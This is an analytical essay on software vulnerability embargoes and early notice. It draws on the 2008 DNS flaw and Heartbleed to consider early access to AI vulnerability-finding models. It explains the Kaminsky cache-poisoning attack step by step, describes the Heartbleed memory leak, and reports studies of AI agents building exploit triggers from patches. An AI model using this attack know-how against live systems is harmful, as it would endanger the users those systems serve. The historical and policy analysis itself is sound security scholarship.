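# Early notice of software flaws under embargo, and what it suggests for early access to AI models

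## What an embargo is and who takes part in one

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software, hardware or a protocol that an attacker can use. An exploit is the working code or method that uses it, and a patch, or fix, is a change that removes the flaw or makes it harder to use. If a flaw affects only one company's product, that company can usually deal with it alone. A flaw is harder to deal with when it affects something many companies share, such as a processor design, a network protocol or a library (ready-made code that other programs build on). Dozens or hundreds of organisations may then have to ship a fix, and until they do, anyone who learns of the flaw can attack their customers.

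People who find software flaws usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means they privately tell those who can fix the flaw and publish after an agreed time. Once several parties share the secret, they need an embargo, which is an agreement to say nothing publicly until a set release date, when the fixes and the announcement come out together. Early notice is information about the flaw that selected parties, called recipients, get before that date.

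CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and companies handle vulnerabilities. Its *Embargo Principles* describes an embargo as an informal agreement among peers, with no contract or legal penalty behind it. Participants can refuse the terms or leave at any time. They comply mostly because a company that breaks one embargo may not be told about the next flaw. CERT/CC wants every embargo to have an unambiguous end date, last between a few days and a few months, and include only the smallest group that can deal with the problem.

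### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Thousands of programs use Pixread, a library invented for this example, to open image files. A researcher, called the finder, discovers that a malformed picture makes Pixread write outside its own memory, so an attacker could run code on any machine that opens the picture.

The finder writes privately to Pixread's maintainers, the two volunteers who look after it. In the disclosure literature, "vendor" means whoever makes or maintains a product, even a free one. The maintainers reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a patch. Almost everyone else waits for them, since there is little to package or install until a patch exists.

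Next the maintainers have to work out who ships Pixread. They can't be sure, because anyone may copy free code without asking. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help. It passes information between finders and affected vendors, and often knows of vendors the finder has never heard of. The list of vendors can grow long. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews published cases, including a 2017 attack on WPA2, the protocol that secures Wi-Fi. The finders of that attack began with at least six vendors, and the number rose to 84.

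Many of Pixread's vendors are downstream distributors, organisations that package others' code for users, such as the Linux distributions Ubuntu and Debian. Almost everyone gets Pixread as part of an operating system rather than from its maintainers, so the fix reaches them through the distributor's package. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, gives the same reason for telling operating system makers early. Under its *Security Policy*, they usually receive details and patches two weeks before the release, for every flaw above the lowest severity.

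During those two weeks, the distributors fit the patch to the older versions they still support, build packages, test them and report what breaks. Their reports can also improve the fix itself. According to OpenSSL's *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020), the patch and the advisory sometimes change several times during this period, occasionally up to the last minute, as distributors send back their results.

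On the release date, the maintainers publish the patch, the distributors publish their packages and the finder publishes a description. Large operators, such as cloud companies and banks, then have to install the fix on thousands of machines. CERT/CC calls anyone who has to install a fix a deployer. End users come last, and they either accept an update or ignore it. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, lists reasons for delay: people fear that an update will break something, need time to test it, run unsupported versions, or don't know that what they use contains the faulty component. For these people, the worst period may begin on the release date, since attackers can read the description too.

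About a week before a release, OpenSSL tells the public only the release date and the severity of the flaws it fixes. Operators can have staff ready, and attackers learn very little about where to look.

### Why the fixes come out together

Suppose one distributor finishes in three days and ships the fix at once. Its own customers are safe, but anyone can now compare the old and new versions of Pixread and work out the flaw from the lines that changed. Every other distributor's customers are still running the old code. FIRST warns vendors that a published fix can reveal the same flaw in somebody else's product.

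Building exploits from patches is an old technique. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, automatically produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches sent out through Windows Update. AI has reduced the skill and money this takes. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, tested an AI agent on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, they gave the agent the patch, the kernel's source code and a virtual machine to experiment on, with no internet access, and asked for a program that would trigger the flaw in the unpatched kernel. The better of their two models succeeded on 56 of the 100 flaws in a single run. Attempts, including failed ones, took about 19 minutes and cost about $4 on average. Triggering a flaw is a necessary step towards a working attack, but the attack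 itself takes further work.

Keeping the source code private helps only somewhat. In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) gave an agent only the compiled packages from before and after 20 Ubuntu security updates. Compiled code is the form in which programs run, and humans find it very hard to read. The agent found the relevant function in 10 of the 20 updates. In six cases, the conventional comparison tools had failed to pass the right function to the model, so better tools would probably raise the score. However, the agent never produced a crash, and in local tests it could show a difference in behaviour between the old and new versions of only one program, tcpdump.

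A vendor that releases its fix early comes close to announcing the flaw, but waiting also puts customers at risk. In *Response Pacing and Synchronization*, CERT/CC asks why vendor A's customers should stay vulnerable because vendor B is slow, and why B's customers should face more danger because A is fast. It thinks there is no single right answer. It advises reminding everyone involved that they will work together again, that a vendor that keeps releasing early will be left out of later cases, and that the fastest vendor this time may be the slowest next time. That seems right, but the case for waiting gets weaker the longer B takes, because an attacker who already knows of the flaw can use it against both vendors' customers while A waits.

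In practice, the fixes often don't come out at the same time. Pu and colleagues note that a patch in the main Linux kernel often takes dozens of days to reach the distributions, and that some patches take more than half a year because they are overlooked.

### Two reasons for early notice

People want early notice for two different reasons. Some must write or test a fix that others will use. Pixread's maintainers and the Linux distributors are in this position, and without early notice, their users have no fix on the release date. Others only want to protect their own systems sooner. A bank that runs Pixread on its servers, for example, could turn off image uploads for a week, but this would protect only the bank and its customers.

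Makers of Linux and similar systems receive embargoed reports through two private mailing lists hosted by the security project Openwall. The lists have the clearest rule on the difference between fixing a flaw for users and protecting one's own systems. Under Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, members may use what they learn to fix the flaw for their users. They may protect their own infrastructure "only in rare extreme cases", and then only the parts most essential to their users' security, with changes that give away as little as possible. To join, a distributor must have users outside its own organisation and a record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. If it takes far longer than that, a head start of a week or two does its users little good.

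Some developers would limit an embargo to people who can help with the fix. Greg KH (2023), a senior Linux developer, wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* that companies and governments had for decades been "pestering" the kernel's security team for access. He argued that letting them in would fix nothing and would only give everyone early access to known problems.

CERT/CC disagrees in part. Its *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* accepts the strict rule for simple cases, where a vendor can deal directly with the companies downstream of it. CERT/CC finds the rule inadequate when a flaw affects critical infrastructure, when it crosses industries that ship software at very different speeds, or when the person who understands the flaw best works for somebody else. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* makes a strong case for a further exception for service providers.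 A provider can sometimes block an attack before any patch exists, and sometimes the flaw threatens the network that has to deliver the patch. This exception raises a problem of fairness, because it is hard to justify telling one provider early and not its competitor.

Many organisations have both reasons. A cloud company may maintain a version of Linux for its customers and run the same code in its own data centres. In 2020 OpenSSL decided that it could give early notice to customers who pay for its premium support, because a few of them could help test fixes. Those customers may help with testing, but they also learn early about flaws in their own systems. A recipient's stated reason is therefore less telling than what other people would lose if the recipient heard nothing until the release date.

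### What each added recipient costs

Each added recipient widens protection but also raises the chance of a leak, even if everyone involved is honest. The security blogger jericho, in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, reckons that a couple of dozen people may see a report inside a single company, including developers, security staff, managers and perhaps lawyers. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a logging library, and is fairly sure that it missed some. Longer embargoes are also more likely to leak, and adding people tends to lengthen them. OpenSSL, for example, found that early notice took up a lot of its time because each recipient needed its own conversation.

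The case for early notice is stronger for distributors than for operators. A distributor protects everyone who uses its system, while an operator mostly protects itself and is not obviously less likely to leak. Coordinators can reduce the risk of leaks by staggering the notice. Those who write the patch need the details at the start, but those who package or install it can be told later, which leaves them less time to leak anything.

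### Disclosure without an embargo

Coordinated disclosure is by far the most common approach. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of it. The best reason for it is that most users can get a fix by the time the public and attackers hear of the flaw. The drawback is that users unknowingly run vulnerable software until then.

Only 4% of the researchers in that survey practised full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once without waiting for a fix. The strongest argument for full disclosure is that attackers may already know about the flaw. If they do, secrecy mainly keeps the victims ignorant, when they could at least switch off the vulnerable program. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) point out in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* that full disclosure also puts pressure on companies that ignore private reports. Coordinated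 disclosure now applies some of the same pressure by setting vendors a deadline, after which the finder publishes. The drawback of full disclosure is that it cannot ensure a patch is available on the day the flaw is announced.

Linux developers often skip the embargo and patch the open code straight away, without mentioning that the change concerns security. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) calls this the "bugs are bugs" culture. Its adherents think almost any kernel mistake might be exploitable, so they favour fixing all of them quickly without drawing attention to any. Outsiders often miss the important fix among so many changes. The Linux kernel documentation contains a better argument for openness, which doesn't depend on the patch going unnoticed. A small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix, because it can overlook legitimate uses of the code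 and has limited means of testing.

It has become less safe to assume that nobody will notice a public fix during an embargo. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a serious kernel flaw, later named Dirty Frag. Kim told a closed list of Linux security engineers what the flaw could do, while the fix went into the public code without that explanation. Someone with no inside knowledge saw the change, worked out what it was for and wrote an exploit. According to jericho, that person published it on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end.

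### The same choice with an AI model

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations a model that finds vulnerabilities before making it generally available. Such early access raises questions similar to those Pixread's maintainers would face about who comes first, for how long, and on what terms. But an embargo covers one known flaw and normally ends with a patch, while a model can go on finding flaws that nobody knew about. Are embargoes a good guide to early access for AI models?

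## Preparing a joint fix in secret: the 2008 DNS flaw

Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. The flaw let an attacker send other people's web traffic and email to the wrong machines within seconds, and most widely used DNS software had it. Competing companies spent more than three months preparing a fix together in secret. This is a good first case because the flaw is simple enough to explain in full and an analyst measured how quickly people installed the fix.

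Kaminsky found the flaw by accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), he was trying to speed up video streaming by making name servers fetch fresh addresses more often than normal. He mentioned the trick to a friend, and only then realised that it could break the security of DNS.

### How the attack works

A home computer usually finds an address by sending the name to a caching resolver, a server that the user's internet provider or employer runs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it works down a hierarchy of other servers. For www.foo.com, a root server refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the server for foo.com, which supplies the address. The resolver sends the address to the computer and keeps a copy for a set period, the "time to live", which can last from seconds to days.

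In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a false address into that store by answering the resolver's query before the real server does. The DNS engineer Paul Vixie had described the idea in 1995, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2008) reminded network operators the day after the announcement. The main defence in 2008 was a random 16-bit number in each query. A resolver ignores any reply that lacks the right number, so an attacker who can't see the query has to guess among 65,536 possibilities.

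A record's time to live also protected resolvers, although nobody had designed it for that. When a guess fails, the resolver stores the real answer, and the attacker has to wait for that answer to expire before trying again. An attacker who gets one guess a day would need more than a century to have an even chance of success.

Kaminsky's attack removes the wait. Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, set out the steps:

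1. The attacker causes the resolver to look up a name. A query from outside may do it, and so may a web page or an email that makes a machine inside the network ask. Because the attacker knows when the lookup starts, forged replies can arrive before the real one.
2. The attacker sends many forged replies, each with a different number. If 100 arrive in time, the odds fall from 65,536 to 1 to about 655 to 1.
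3. The attacker asks for names that don't exist, such as 1.foo.com, 2.foo.com and 3.foo.com. The resolver has no stored answer for any of them, so every name gives the attacker another attempt straight away.
4. Each forged reply refers the resolver to www.foo.com for the answer and carries an additional record with a false address for www.foo.com.

The last step makes the attack useful, because nobody visits 83.foo.com and a false address for that name alone would achieve nothing. Since 1997, resolvers had ignored additional records about unrelated domains, but 83.foo.com and www.foo.com belong to the same domain, and real servers routinely send such referrals. The resolver therefore stores the false address for www.foo.com, and everyone who uses that resolver to reach the site connects to the attacker's machine.

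An attacker could even poison the entry for .com and then choose which sites to intercept. Email was at risk too, including password-reset messages. The certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity were also at risk, because the companies that issue them often confirmed who owned a domain by sending an email or looking up a web page.

### What the fix changed

Suppose 100 forged replies with different numbers reach the resolver in each attempt. The chance of success is 100/65,536 per attempt, so the chance of at least one success after *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 100/65,536)^*n*. That chance passes one half at about 454 attempts. Kaminsky told MIT Technology Review that some of his test attacks took only ten seconds.

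The fix made attackers guess a second number, the query's source port, which tells the computer which program should get the reply. Many resolvers had chosen one port at startup and used it for every query. A patched resolver picks a new port at random each time. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a set of slides by a CERT analyst, put the gain at about 14 bits, which multiplies the possibilities by roughly 16,000.

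| | Query number only | Query number and random port |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 65,536 | about 1.07 billion |
| Chance of success per attempt, with 100 forged replies | 1 in 655 | 1 in 10.7 million |
| Attempts for an even chance | about 454 | about 7.4 million |
| Time, if 454 attempts take ten seconds | ten seconds | about 45 hours |

The patch made the attack harder but did not remove the underlying flaw. A patched resolver still can't distinguish a real reply from a forgery with the right two numbers. An attacker now has to send far more traffic, around 744 million forged replies for an even chance of success, and an operator may notice a flood that lasts for days. Kaminsky thought that this much traffic was "not necessarily too much" for a well-connected attacker. Some firewalls and routers also rewrite the source ports of traffic passing through them, and could replace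 the random ports with predictable ones.

The lasting remedy was DNSSEC, a system in which domain owners sign their records so that resolvers can check them. It already existed, but Internet News' *DNS at Risk From Multivendor Cache Poisoning* (2008) cites a 2007 study that found it running on only 0.002% of DNS servers. DNSSEC protects a domain only if its owner has signed the records, so no software company could have delivered it to everyone in July.

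In his slides, Kaminsky discusses one of the narrower fixes, a one-character patch that would make resolvers refuse to replace a stored name server record until it expired. But if Google moved its name servers, resolvers might keep using the old ones for up to 95 hours, and Kaminsky didn't believe any operator would risk such an outage. He also knew of about 15 variants of the attack, and random ports made all of them harder without changing how DNS behaved.

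Daniel J. Bernstein had built random ports into his own DNS program, djbdns, years earlier. The companies chose this fix partly for secrecy, because it was a general defence against guessing and didn't point to Kaminsky's particular trick.

### From one phone call to about 150 vendors

One of Kaminsky's first calls was to Vixie, who by then was president of the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), the non-profit that maintains BIND, the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in 20 seconds, and Kaminsky answered his objections in another 20. Vixie then told him never to repeat it to anyone over an unsecured mobile phone. Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem* adds that the two agreed to talk only in person, over landlines or by encrypted email.

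Internet Systems Consortium (2008) dates the first contacts with vendors to February. CERT/CC learned of the flaw on 19 March, and sixteen people met at Microsoft's campus in Redmond on 31 March. They came from the main makers of DNS software and equipment, including Microsoft, Cisco, Sun and Nominum, and from the small group of leading DNS engineers. MIT Technology Review also mentions people from the US government. Some had travelled from as far as Finland, and many did not know why they were there until Kaminsky showed his slides.

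*DNS* (O'Connor, 2008) described the preparations from Microsoft's side. The company held the meeting straight after CanSecWest, a security conference, so that as many of the right experts as possible could attend, and its staff reviewed the list of invitees. They expected a difficult day because the group had to coordinate open-source software, commercial software and software built into devices, which all reach users in different ways. By the end, the group had a plan, a schedule and agreed channels of communication.

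The group set the release for 8 July, the day of Microsoft's regular monthly updates. (One of Faber's slides misprints the date as 7 August.) Kaminsky would explain the flaw a month later at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. His talk gave everyone a deadline that no single company could move, and Vixie brought it up whenever a vendor complained about the cost or the work. He told Santa Clara Magazine that it had been good to set the deadline before showing people the flaw.

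Sixteen people couldn't speak for everyone who shipped DNS code, so after the meeting CERT/CC contacted about 150 vendors in two rounds. It first sent a survey without technical details to find companies that had written their own DNS software. The second message contained the details and the timetable. The survey was an easy precaution, because a company could say whether it had such software without learning what was wrong with it.

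The CERT Coordination Center's public advisory VU#800113, *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), lists formal notice to Microsoft on 14 April, to many makers of network equipment on 21 April and to most makers of operating systems on 5 May. Some companies already knew of the flaw, including Microsoft, which had hosted the March meeting. Most Linux distributions on the list had about nine weeks' notice, compared with the two weeks that OpenSSL now usually gives.

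A few vendors with affected products were told of the flaw only after it was public. The advisory lists 9 July as the date of notice to dnsmasq, a small DNS program, and 10 July for Secure Computing, whose firewalls needed updates. Some omissions are hard to avoid in a search for everyone who uses a shared protocol, and these two seem to have harmed only the vendors' own customers.

Early notice didn't guarantee a fix on the day of the announcement either. The advisory lists OpenBSD, a free operating system, as notified on 5 May. Its developers changed their main code on 9 July but didn't publish patches for the released versions until 23 July. That was more than two weeks after the announcement, and the details of the flaw were already public.

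Almost everyone notified of the flaw before 8 July was told so that they could write or ship a fix. Internet providers, companies with their own resolvers and most security researchers first heard of it on the release date, along with everyone else.

### Patching without knowing why

On 8 July the vendors released their patches, and Kaminsky announced that DNS had a serious design flaw. He said that the patches made queries harder to guess, but he did not explain how an attacker could get enough guesses to succeed. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days.

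He withheld the reason because the flaw was so easy to understand that even a short explanation would have been enough for an attacker. ISC's slides compare the flaw to the arrow hidden in the FedEx logo, which people can't stop seeing once they notice it. Kaminsky said on the announcement call that the published information was "not enough" to reverse engineer the flaw.

Almost everything on a network depends on DNS, so operators are cautious about changing it, and the patch failed with some corporate firewalls. ISC offered its tested patches alongside beta versions that performed better on servers handling 10,000 or more queries a second. Busy providers had to choose between them without being able to judge how urgent the choice was. Sandy Wilbourn of Nominum recalled telling clients that they really needed the new version, "but we can't tell you exactly what for".

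Bejtlich (2008) explained the operators' complaint in *Speculation* on 18 July. People who advise management, he wrote, can't simply tell their executives to "trust Dan", because they have to weigh costs against benefits. Much of what was known also made the announcement look like old news, since engineers had been discussing cache poisoning for years.

A few operators did get private warnings. Kaminsky spent months on the phone to companies that would make attractive targets, including certificate authorities (the companies that issue website certificates), social networks and internet providers. His slides list Google, Yahoo, PayPal, eBay and Facebook among those that fixed their systems, and he thanked the certificate authorities for keeping the flaw secret while they patched in July. A strict rule of telling only those who write fixes for others would have excluded these companies. The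 exception makes particular sense for certificate authorities, because an attacker who fooled one might get a certificate for somebody else's website, and the victims would be people who had never dealt with that authority.

### How the secret got out

The lack of detail also annoyed security researchers. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security publicly doubted that the announcement was important. Another researcher, Dino Dai Zovi, noted how well the timing suited Kaminsky's appearance at Black Hat. On 9 July Kaminsky held a call with a handful of sceptics, swore them to secrecy and told them everything. The call persuaded them, and Ptacek advised his readers to "patch now, ask questions later", but it also meant that people who had no fix to write now knew the secret.

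On 21 July the German researcher Halvar Flake published a guess at what the flaw was. *DNS Speculation* (Flake, 2008) praised most of Kaminsky's handling of the flaw but objected to the ban on discussion. Flake argued that if an average person with some background in security needed *N* days to work out the flaw, a clever criminal with money at stake might need only a quarter of that. If everyone kept quiet, nobody would find out what *N* was, and operators would believe they had a month when they might have a day.

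Flake had done almost no work on protocols. He had been reading a beginner's text on DNS for a few minutes every other evening, and he called his guess "almost certainly wrong", but it was close. In his version, the attacker requests a series of made-up .com names and forges replies that refer the resolver to another company's name server, giving the attacker's address as that server's. This includes both essential parts of the attack: the endless supply of fresh names and the false data that comes with the reply.

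Flake's guess was one of many and might not have mattered much, but later that day a full explanation that Ptacek had drafted for August appeared on Matasano's blog. *Kaminsky DNS Flaw Details Leaked Accidentally* (Prince, 2008) quotes the post as confirming that Flake had "figured out the flaw". The company soon removed the post, and Ptacek apologised for what he called an error, but by then other sites and feed readers had copies. *DNS issue accidentally leaked?* (Dagon, 2008) points out that the apology made matters worse, because it showed attackers which guess was right.

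Exploits followed quickly. On 22 July people were sharing links to the explanation in underground chat channels. On 23 July Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks for security testing, included a working exploit, and two more came out the next day. By 30 July Faber had confirmation that attackers were using the flaw. In one early case, they altered an AT&T server so that people looking for Google got a fake home page full of advertisements.

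The details stayed out of public view for 13 days after the release. Kaminsky had asked for a month, but later said he would gladly take 13 days over none.

Kaminsky also told the audience at Black Hat on 6 August that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, had found the flaw within 51 hours of the announcement. Claburn (2008), in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*, thought this made the attempt at secrecy look wiser, since there were many other ways to run the attack that nobody had found yet. The discovery is better evidence for Flake's view. De Boer had no inside information, but he knew that a serious flaw existed and what the patch changed, as did every attacker. For at least one capable person, then, *N* was about two days. The secret lasted another eleven days partly because de Boer didn't publish.

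### How quickly people patched

Faber's measurements relied on the fact that anyone who can see a machine's traffic can tell whether the machine has the patch. He used flow records, which list the sender, receiver, ports and time of each exchange but not its contents. He counted machines as vulnerable if they kept using one source port or moved through ports in a predictable order, and as patched if their ports changed at random.

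Faber applied this to two groups. For home users, he looked at the queries their machines sent to resolvers, so the figures describe the customers' own equipment and not their providers' servers. About 70% were vulnerable at release and 47% after the first weekend. The figure improved little in the second week, and by 4 August patching had more or less finished. The early drop is consistent with automatic updates, although Faber didn't give a cause.

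For servers, Faber looked at the queries that resolvers sent to the rest of the internet. The share of vulnerable servers began at 62% and fell by about 10 points in the first week, then by about 8 points a week, leaving 25% after a month. He also estimated that 5 to 10% of machines had the problem with gateways that rewrite ports.

At those rates, about 45% of the servers were still vulnerable when the details leaked on 21 July. If the secret had held until Kaminsky's talk, close to 25% would have been vulnerable when the details came out.

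Kaminsky found that 85% of the name servers people tested on his website were vulnerable on 8 and 9 July, and just over 50% on 25 July. That sample is less reliable than Faber's, because it includes only people who had heard of the flaw and cared enough to check. In August he estimated that 30 to 40% of name servers were still unpatched. He reported that 70% of the 500 largest US companies had patched, 15% had tried but run into trouble with address-sharing equipment, and 15% had done nothing.

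Santa Clara Magazine reports that the organisers had expected half of the vulnerable servers to be fixed within a year, and that two-thirds were fixed within a month, most of them before the leak. The two-thirds figure roughly fits Faber's data, in which the vulnerable share fell from 62% to 25%, meaning that operators fixed about 60% of the vulnerable servers he was watching. But by his rates, fewer than half of those repairs came before the leak on 21 July.

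### Whether the process worked

Faber concluded that "responsible disclosure worked". He thought the long private preparation added very little risk, a month between releasing the patch and explaining the flaw would have been enough, and the early leak caused attacks before people had finished patching. He worked for CERT, which had coordinated the release, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, was much more pessimistic in *The DNS Vulnerability*, published on Schneier on Security. He thought that too many people knew the secret for it to last, and that other clever people who understood the general idea would work out the rest. He was also sure that criminals had learned the details before the public did.

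For the months before the release, the record supports Faber. The flaw stayed secret for 14 weeks after the Redmond meeting, while CERT/CC contacted about 150 vendors, many of which had programmers preparing patches. If the number of people had been the main problem, the secret should have got out then. Faber was also watching underground chat channels, and the only reaction to the announcement that he reported was "haha nice". That is weak evidence, because a criminal who already knew of the flaw had good reason to keep quiet, but Schneier offered no evidence of an earlier leak.

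Schneier was closer to the truth about the period after 8 July. By then it was public knowledge that DNS had a serious flaw and what the patch did about it. De Boer worked out the flaw in two days, and Flake came close in under two weeks. The slip at Matasano was avoidable, but someone else would probably have published the answer in the 16 days left before the talk.

Keeping the reason secret probably did not slow patching much. Servers in Faber's sample kept improving at roughly the same pace after 21 July, when operators could read the explanation and watch exploits appear. Bejtlich's argument suggests that secrecy should have slowed patching, since executives had so little information, but most of the delay probably had more ordinary causes, such as testing and staff time. Patching had almost stopped after a month, so further silence would have protected few additional people, which supports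 Faber's point about the 30 days.

The better criticism of Faber's verdict is that the case had unusual advantages. The patch hid the flaw, and one well-connected researcher could reach the right people by phone. Kaminsky wrote that "we got lucky with this bug". No one knows how much harm the attacks did, either. Kaminsky suspected that there had been many more than the public heard about, because victims prefer not to talk.

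Schneier argued that finding holes and rushing to patch them is a poor substitute for designing software well. His example was Bernstein's program, which resisted Kaminsky's attack even though nobody had foreseen the attack. He was right, but operators in July 2008 had to protect the software they were already running. DNSSEC took much longer. Engineers signed the DNS root in July 2010 and .com in April 2011, according to eSecurity Planet's *The Black Hat Kaminsky DNS Flaw*. In 2016 Vixie said that the Kaminsky flaw had created the drive for DNSSEC, and that some servers still didn't have the 2008 patch.

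## Choosing whom to tell first: Heartbleed

In 2008, almost everyone who got early notice of the DNS flaw had to write a fix for others to use. In 2014, by contrast, several of the first companies to hear about Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, were protecting their own servers. Most of the distributors whose packages everyone else relied on got a vague warning on the last morning before the flaw became public, or no warning at all.

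### A missing length check

Websites whose addresses begin with "https" encrypt their traffic, and many use OpenSSL to do it. Either end of an encrypted connection can send a "heartbeat", a short message that the other end sends back to show it is still there. The message contains some data and a number for the data's length. From version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, OpenSSL did not check that this number matched the data's actual length. An attacker could send one byte, give its length as about 65,000, and get back that byte followed by up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory.

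The attacker needed no password, could repeat the request at will and usually left no trace. *Heartbleed* (Sovanto, 2014), a set of slides from Finland's National Cyber Security Centre, records how quickly the centre's staff found sensitive data in the leaked memory. They received a test tool at 20:35 on 3 April, had extracted login details by 23:42 and had a private key by 02:45.

A website proves its identity with a secret called a private key. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site and may be able to decrypt traffic recorded earlier. The patch was simple, since OpenSSL only had to discard any heartbeat whose stated length was greater than the length of its data, but it could not undo the theft of a key. Operators also had to create new keys, get new certificates and revoke (cancel) the old ones, and then users had to change their passwords. In *The Human Side of Heartbleed*,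 Schneier (2014) thought the announcement had to be so public because of these extra steps.

### Two discoveries in two weeks

Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found the flaw first. Codenomicon, a Finnish company that makes security testing tools, found it independently about two weeks later and reported it to the Finnish centre. By then Google had told OpenSSL, and Cloudflare also knew. Akamai knew by the next day. Both companies run content networks, which deliver pages to visitors on behalf of websites.

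Most of the times below come from a public mailing-list thread in which the people involved reconstructed the events that week. In *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, Perez (2014) drew up the first timeline for Debian, and others corrected it. Times are in UTC, including those converted from Finnish time.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Google, having found the flaw, writes a patch and starts fixing its own servers |
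| 31 March | Cloudflare patches |
| 1 April | Google reports the flaw to OpenSSL |
| 3 April, about 06:30 | Codenomicon finds the flaw |
| 3 April, about 11:30 | Codenomicon reports it to the Finnish centre |
| 4 April | Akamai patches |
| 6 April, US time | OpenSSL tells Red Hat, a Linux distributor |
| 7 April, 06:10 | Red Hat emails other distributors, giving a release date of 9 April and offering details on request |
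| 7 April, about 11:30 | Ubuntu's security team sees the email and asks for details |
| 7 April, 15:19 | The Finnish centre sends OpenSSL a detailed report |
| 7 April, 16:53 | OpenSSL records the fix privately in its code |
| 7 April, about 17:27 | The first public notice of the fix goes out |
| 7 April, 17:49 | OpenSSL announces the fixed version |
| 7 April, 18:00 | Cloudflare publishes a blog post |
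| 7 April, 19:00 | Codenomicon opens heartbleed.com |
| 7 April, about 20:00 | The first probes reach decoy servers in Finland |
| 9 April | Planned release date |

It is uncertain when Google and Codenomicon each discovered the flaw. The Illawarra Mercury, an Australian newspaper, reported that 21 March was the date of Google's patch, and that Google sources put the company's discovery no earlier than 1 March. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014), the fullest study of the flaw, dates Codenomicon's discovery to 2 April. Eronen, who worked on the case at the Finnish centre, gave the morning of 3 April, which is probably more accurate.

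### Why OpenSSL didn't wait until 9 April

OpenSSL published a little over two hours after the Finnish report arrived. Seifried, of Red Hat's security team, had no inside account of the decision but gave an impression of the likely reasoning in the same thread. Seifried suggested that if two groups had each found the flaw and had a working test for it, attackers probably had one too, so it was better to tell everyone at once than to wait two more days.

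According to Sovanto, OpenSSL's developers suspected even before the Finnish report that somebody was leaking the flaw. The Verge's *How do you fix two-thirds of the web in secret?* adds that nobody knew who had told the Finnish agency, so OpenSSL had to assume the flaw was no longer secret. Mark Cox of OpenSSL told the Illawarra Mercury that Google had mentioned notifying "some infrastructure providers under embargo", but that he didn't have their names. Without a list of recipients, OpenSSL had more difficulty judging whether the flaw had leaked.

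The flaw went unnoticed for two years, then was found twice in two weeks. Sovanto attributes this to two recent flaws in other encryption software, one at Apple and one in a library called GnuTLS, which had led researchers to look in the same place. That counts in favour of publishing quickly, because criminals could read the same news.

Eronen told the Illawarra Mercury that OpenSSL should have kept the flaw secret for longer so that many websites could patch before the public heard, though he accepted that telling more people made leaks more likely. Meissner, of the distributor SUSE, disagreed, even though SUSE lost its preparation time because of the early release. Meissner thought any sign that such a serious flaw was public justified an immediate release.

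Later evidence suggests that two more days would have been fairly safe. Codenomicon had been running decoy servers since 4 April, and they received no probes until after publication. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic, some of it going back months, from three research networks and a decoy server on Amazon's cloud, and found no attempt to use the flaw before 7 April. This is good evidence against widespread scanning, but a careful attacker with a few chosen targets would probably not have shown up in these records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had information suggesting one possible attack in November 2013.

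OpenSSL knew little of this on 7 April, so its decision was defensible, but the earlier delays are harder to justify. Google had a patch on 21 March and took 11 days to tell OpenSSL, which took another five to tell Red Hat. If both had passed the news on immediately, the distributors could have had about two weeks' notice without anyone changing the release date. Perez asked why the coordination couldn't have started when OpenSSL first heard of the flaw, and nobody in the thread had an answer.

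Patrick Gray, a security podcaster, thought 11 days was quick for a flaw that had existed for two years. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, pointed out that Google might have had a million servers to patch. That explains why Google needed time, but Google could have told OpenSSL while it was patching. The most likely reason it waited is that OpenSSL might have published the flaw before Google had finished patching. Earlier publication would have been bad for Google's users, though better for users of most other services.

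The Finnish side also took four days to notify OpenSSL. Zalewski, a security researcher, found it "somewhat perplexing" that Codenomicon had time to register heartbleed.com two days before OpenSSL heard from the centre. Eronen replied that the centre had spent the time reproducing the flaw, assessing its impact and writing the technical report. That work was sensible, but the Finnish side could have sent OpenSSL a one-line email on 3 April warning that it had less time than it thought.

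### Who heard, and from whom

No one published a list of recipients or a rule for choosing them. The table draws on the mailing-list thread, Durumeric and colleagues, and the Illawarra Mercury. The last column gives each organisation's best argument for getting early notice, whether or not anyone made it at the time.

| Organisation | When it heard | From whom | Case for early notice |
|---|---|---|---|
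| Google | By 21 March | Its own researcher | Found the flaw and could patch its own services |
| Cloudflare | By 31 March | Disputed, probably someone at Google | Handles encrypted traffic for its customers' sites |
| Akamai | By 4 April | Someone in the "OpenSSL community" | Does the same work as Cloudflare |
| Facebook | Before 7 April | Undisclosed | Could protect its own very many users |
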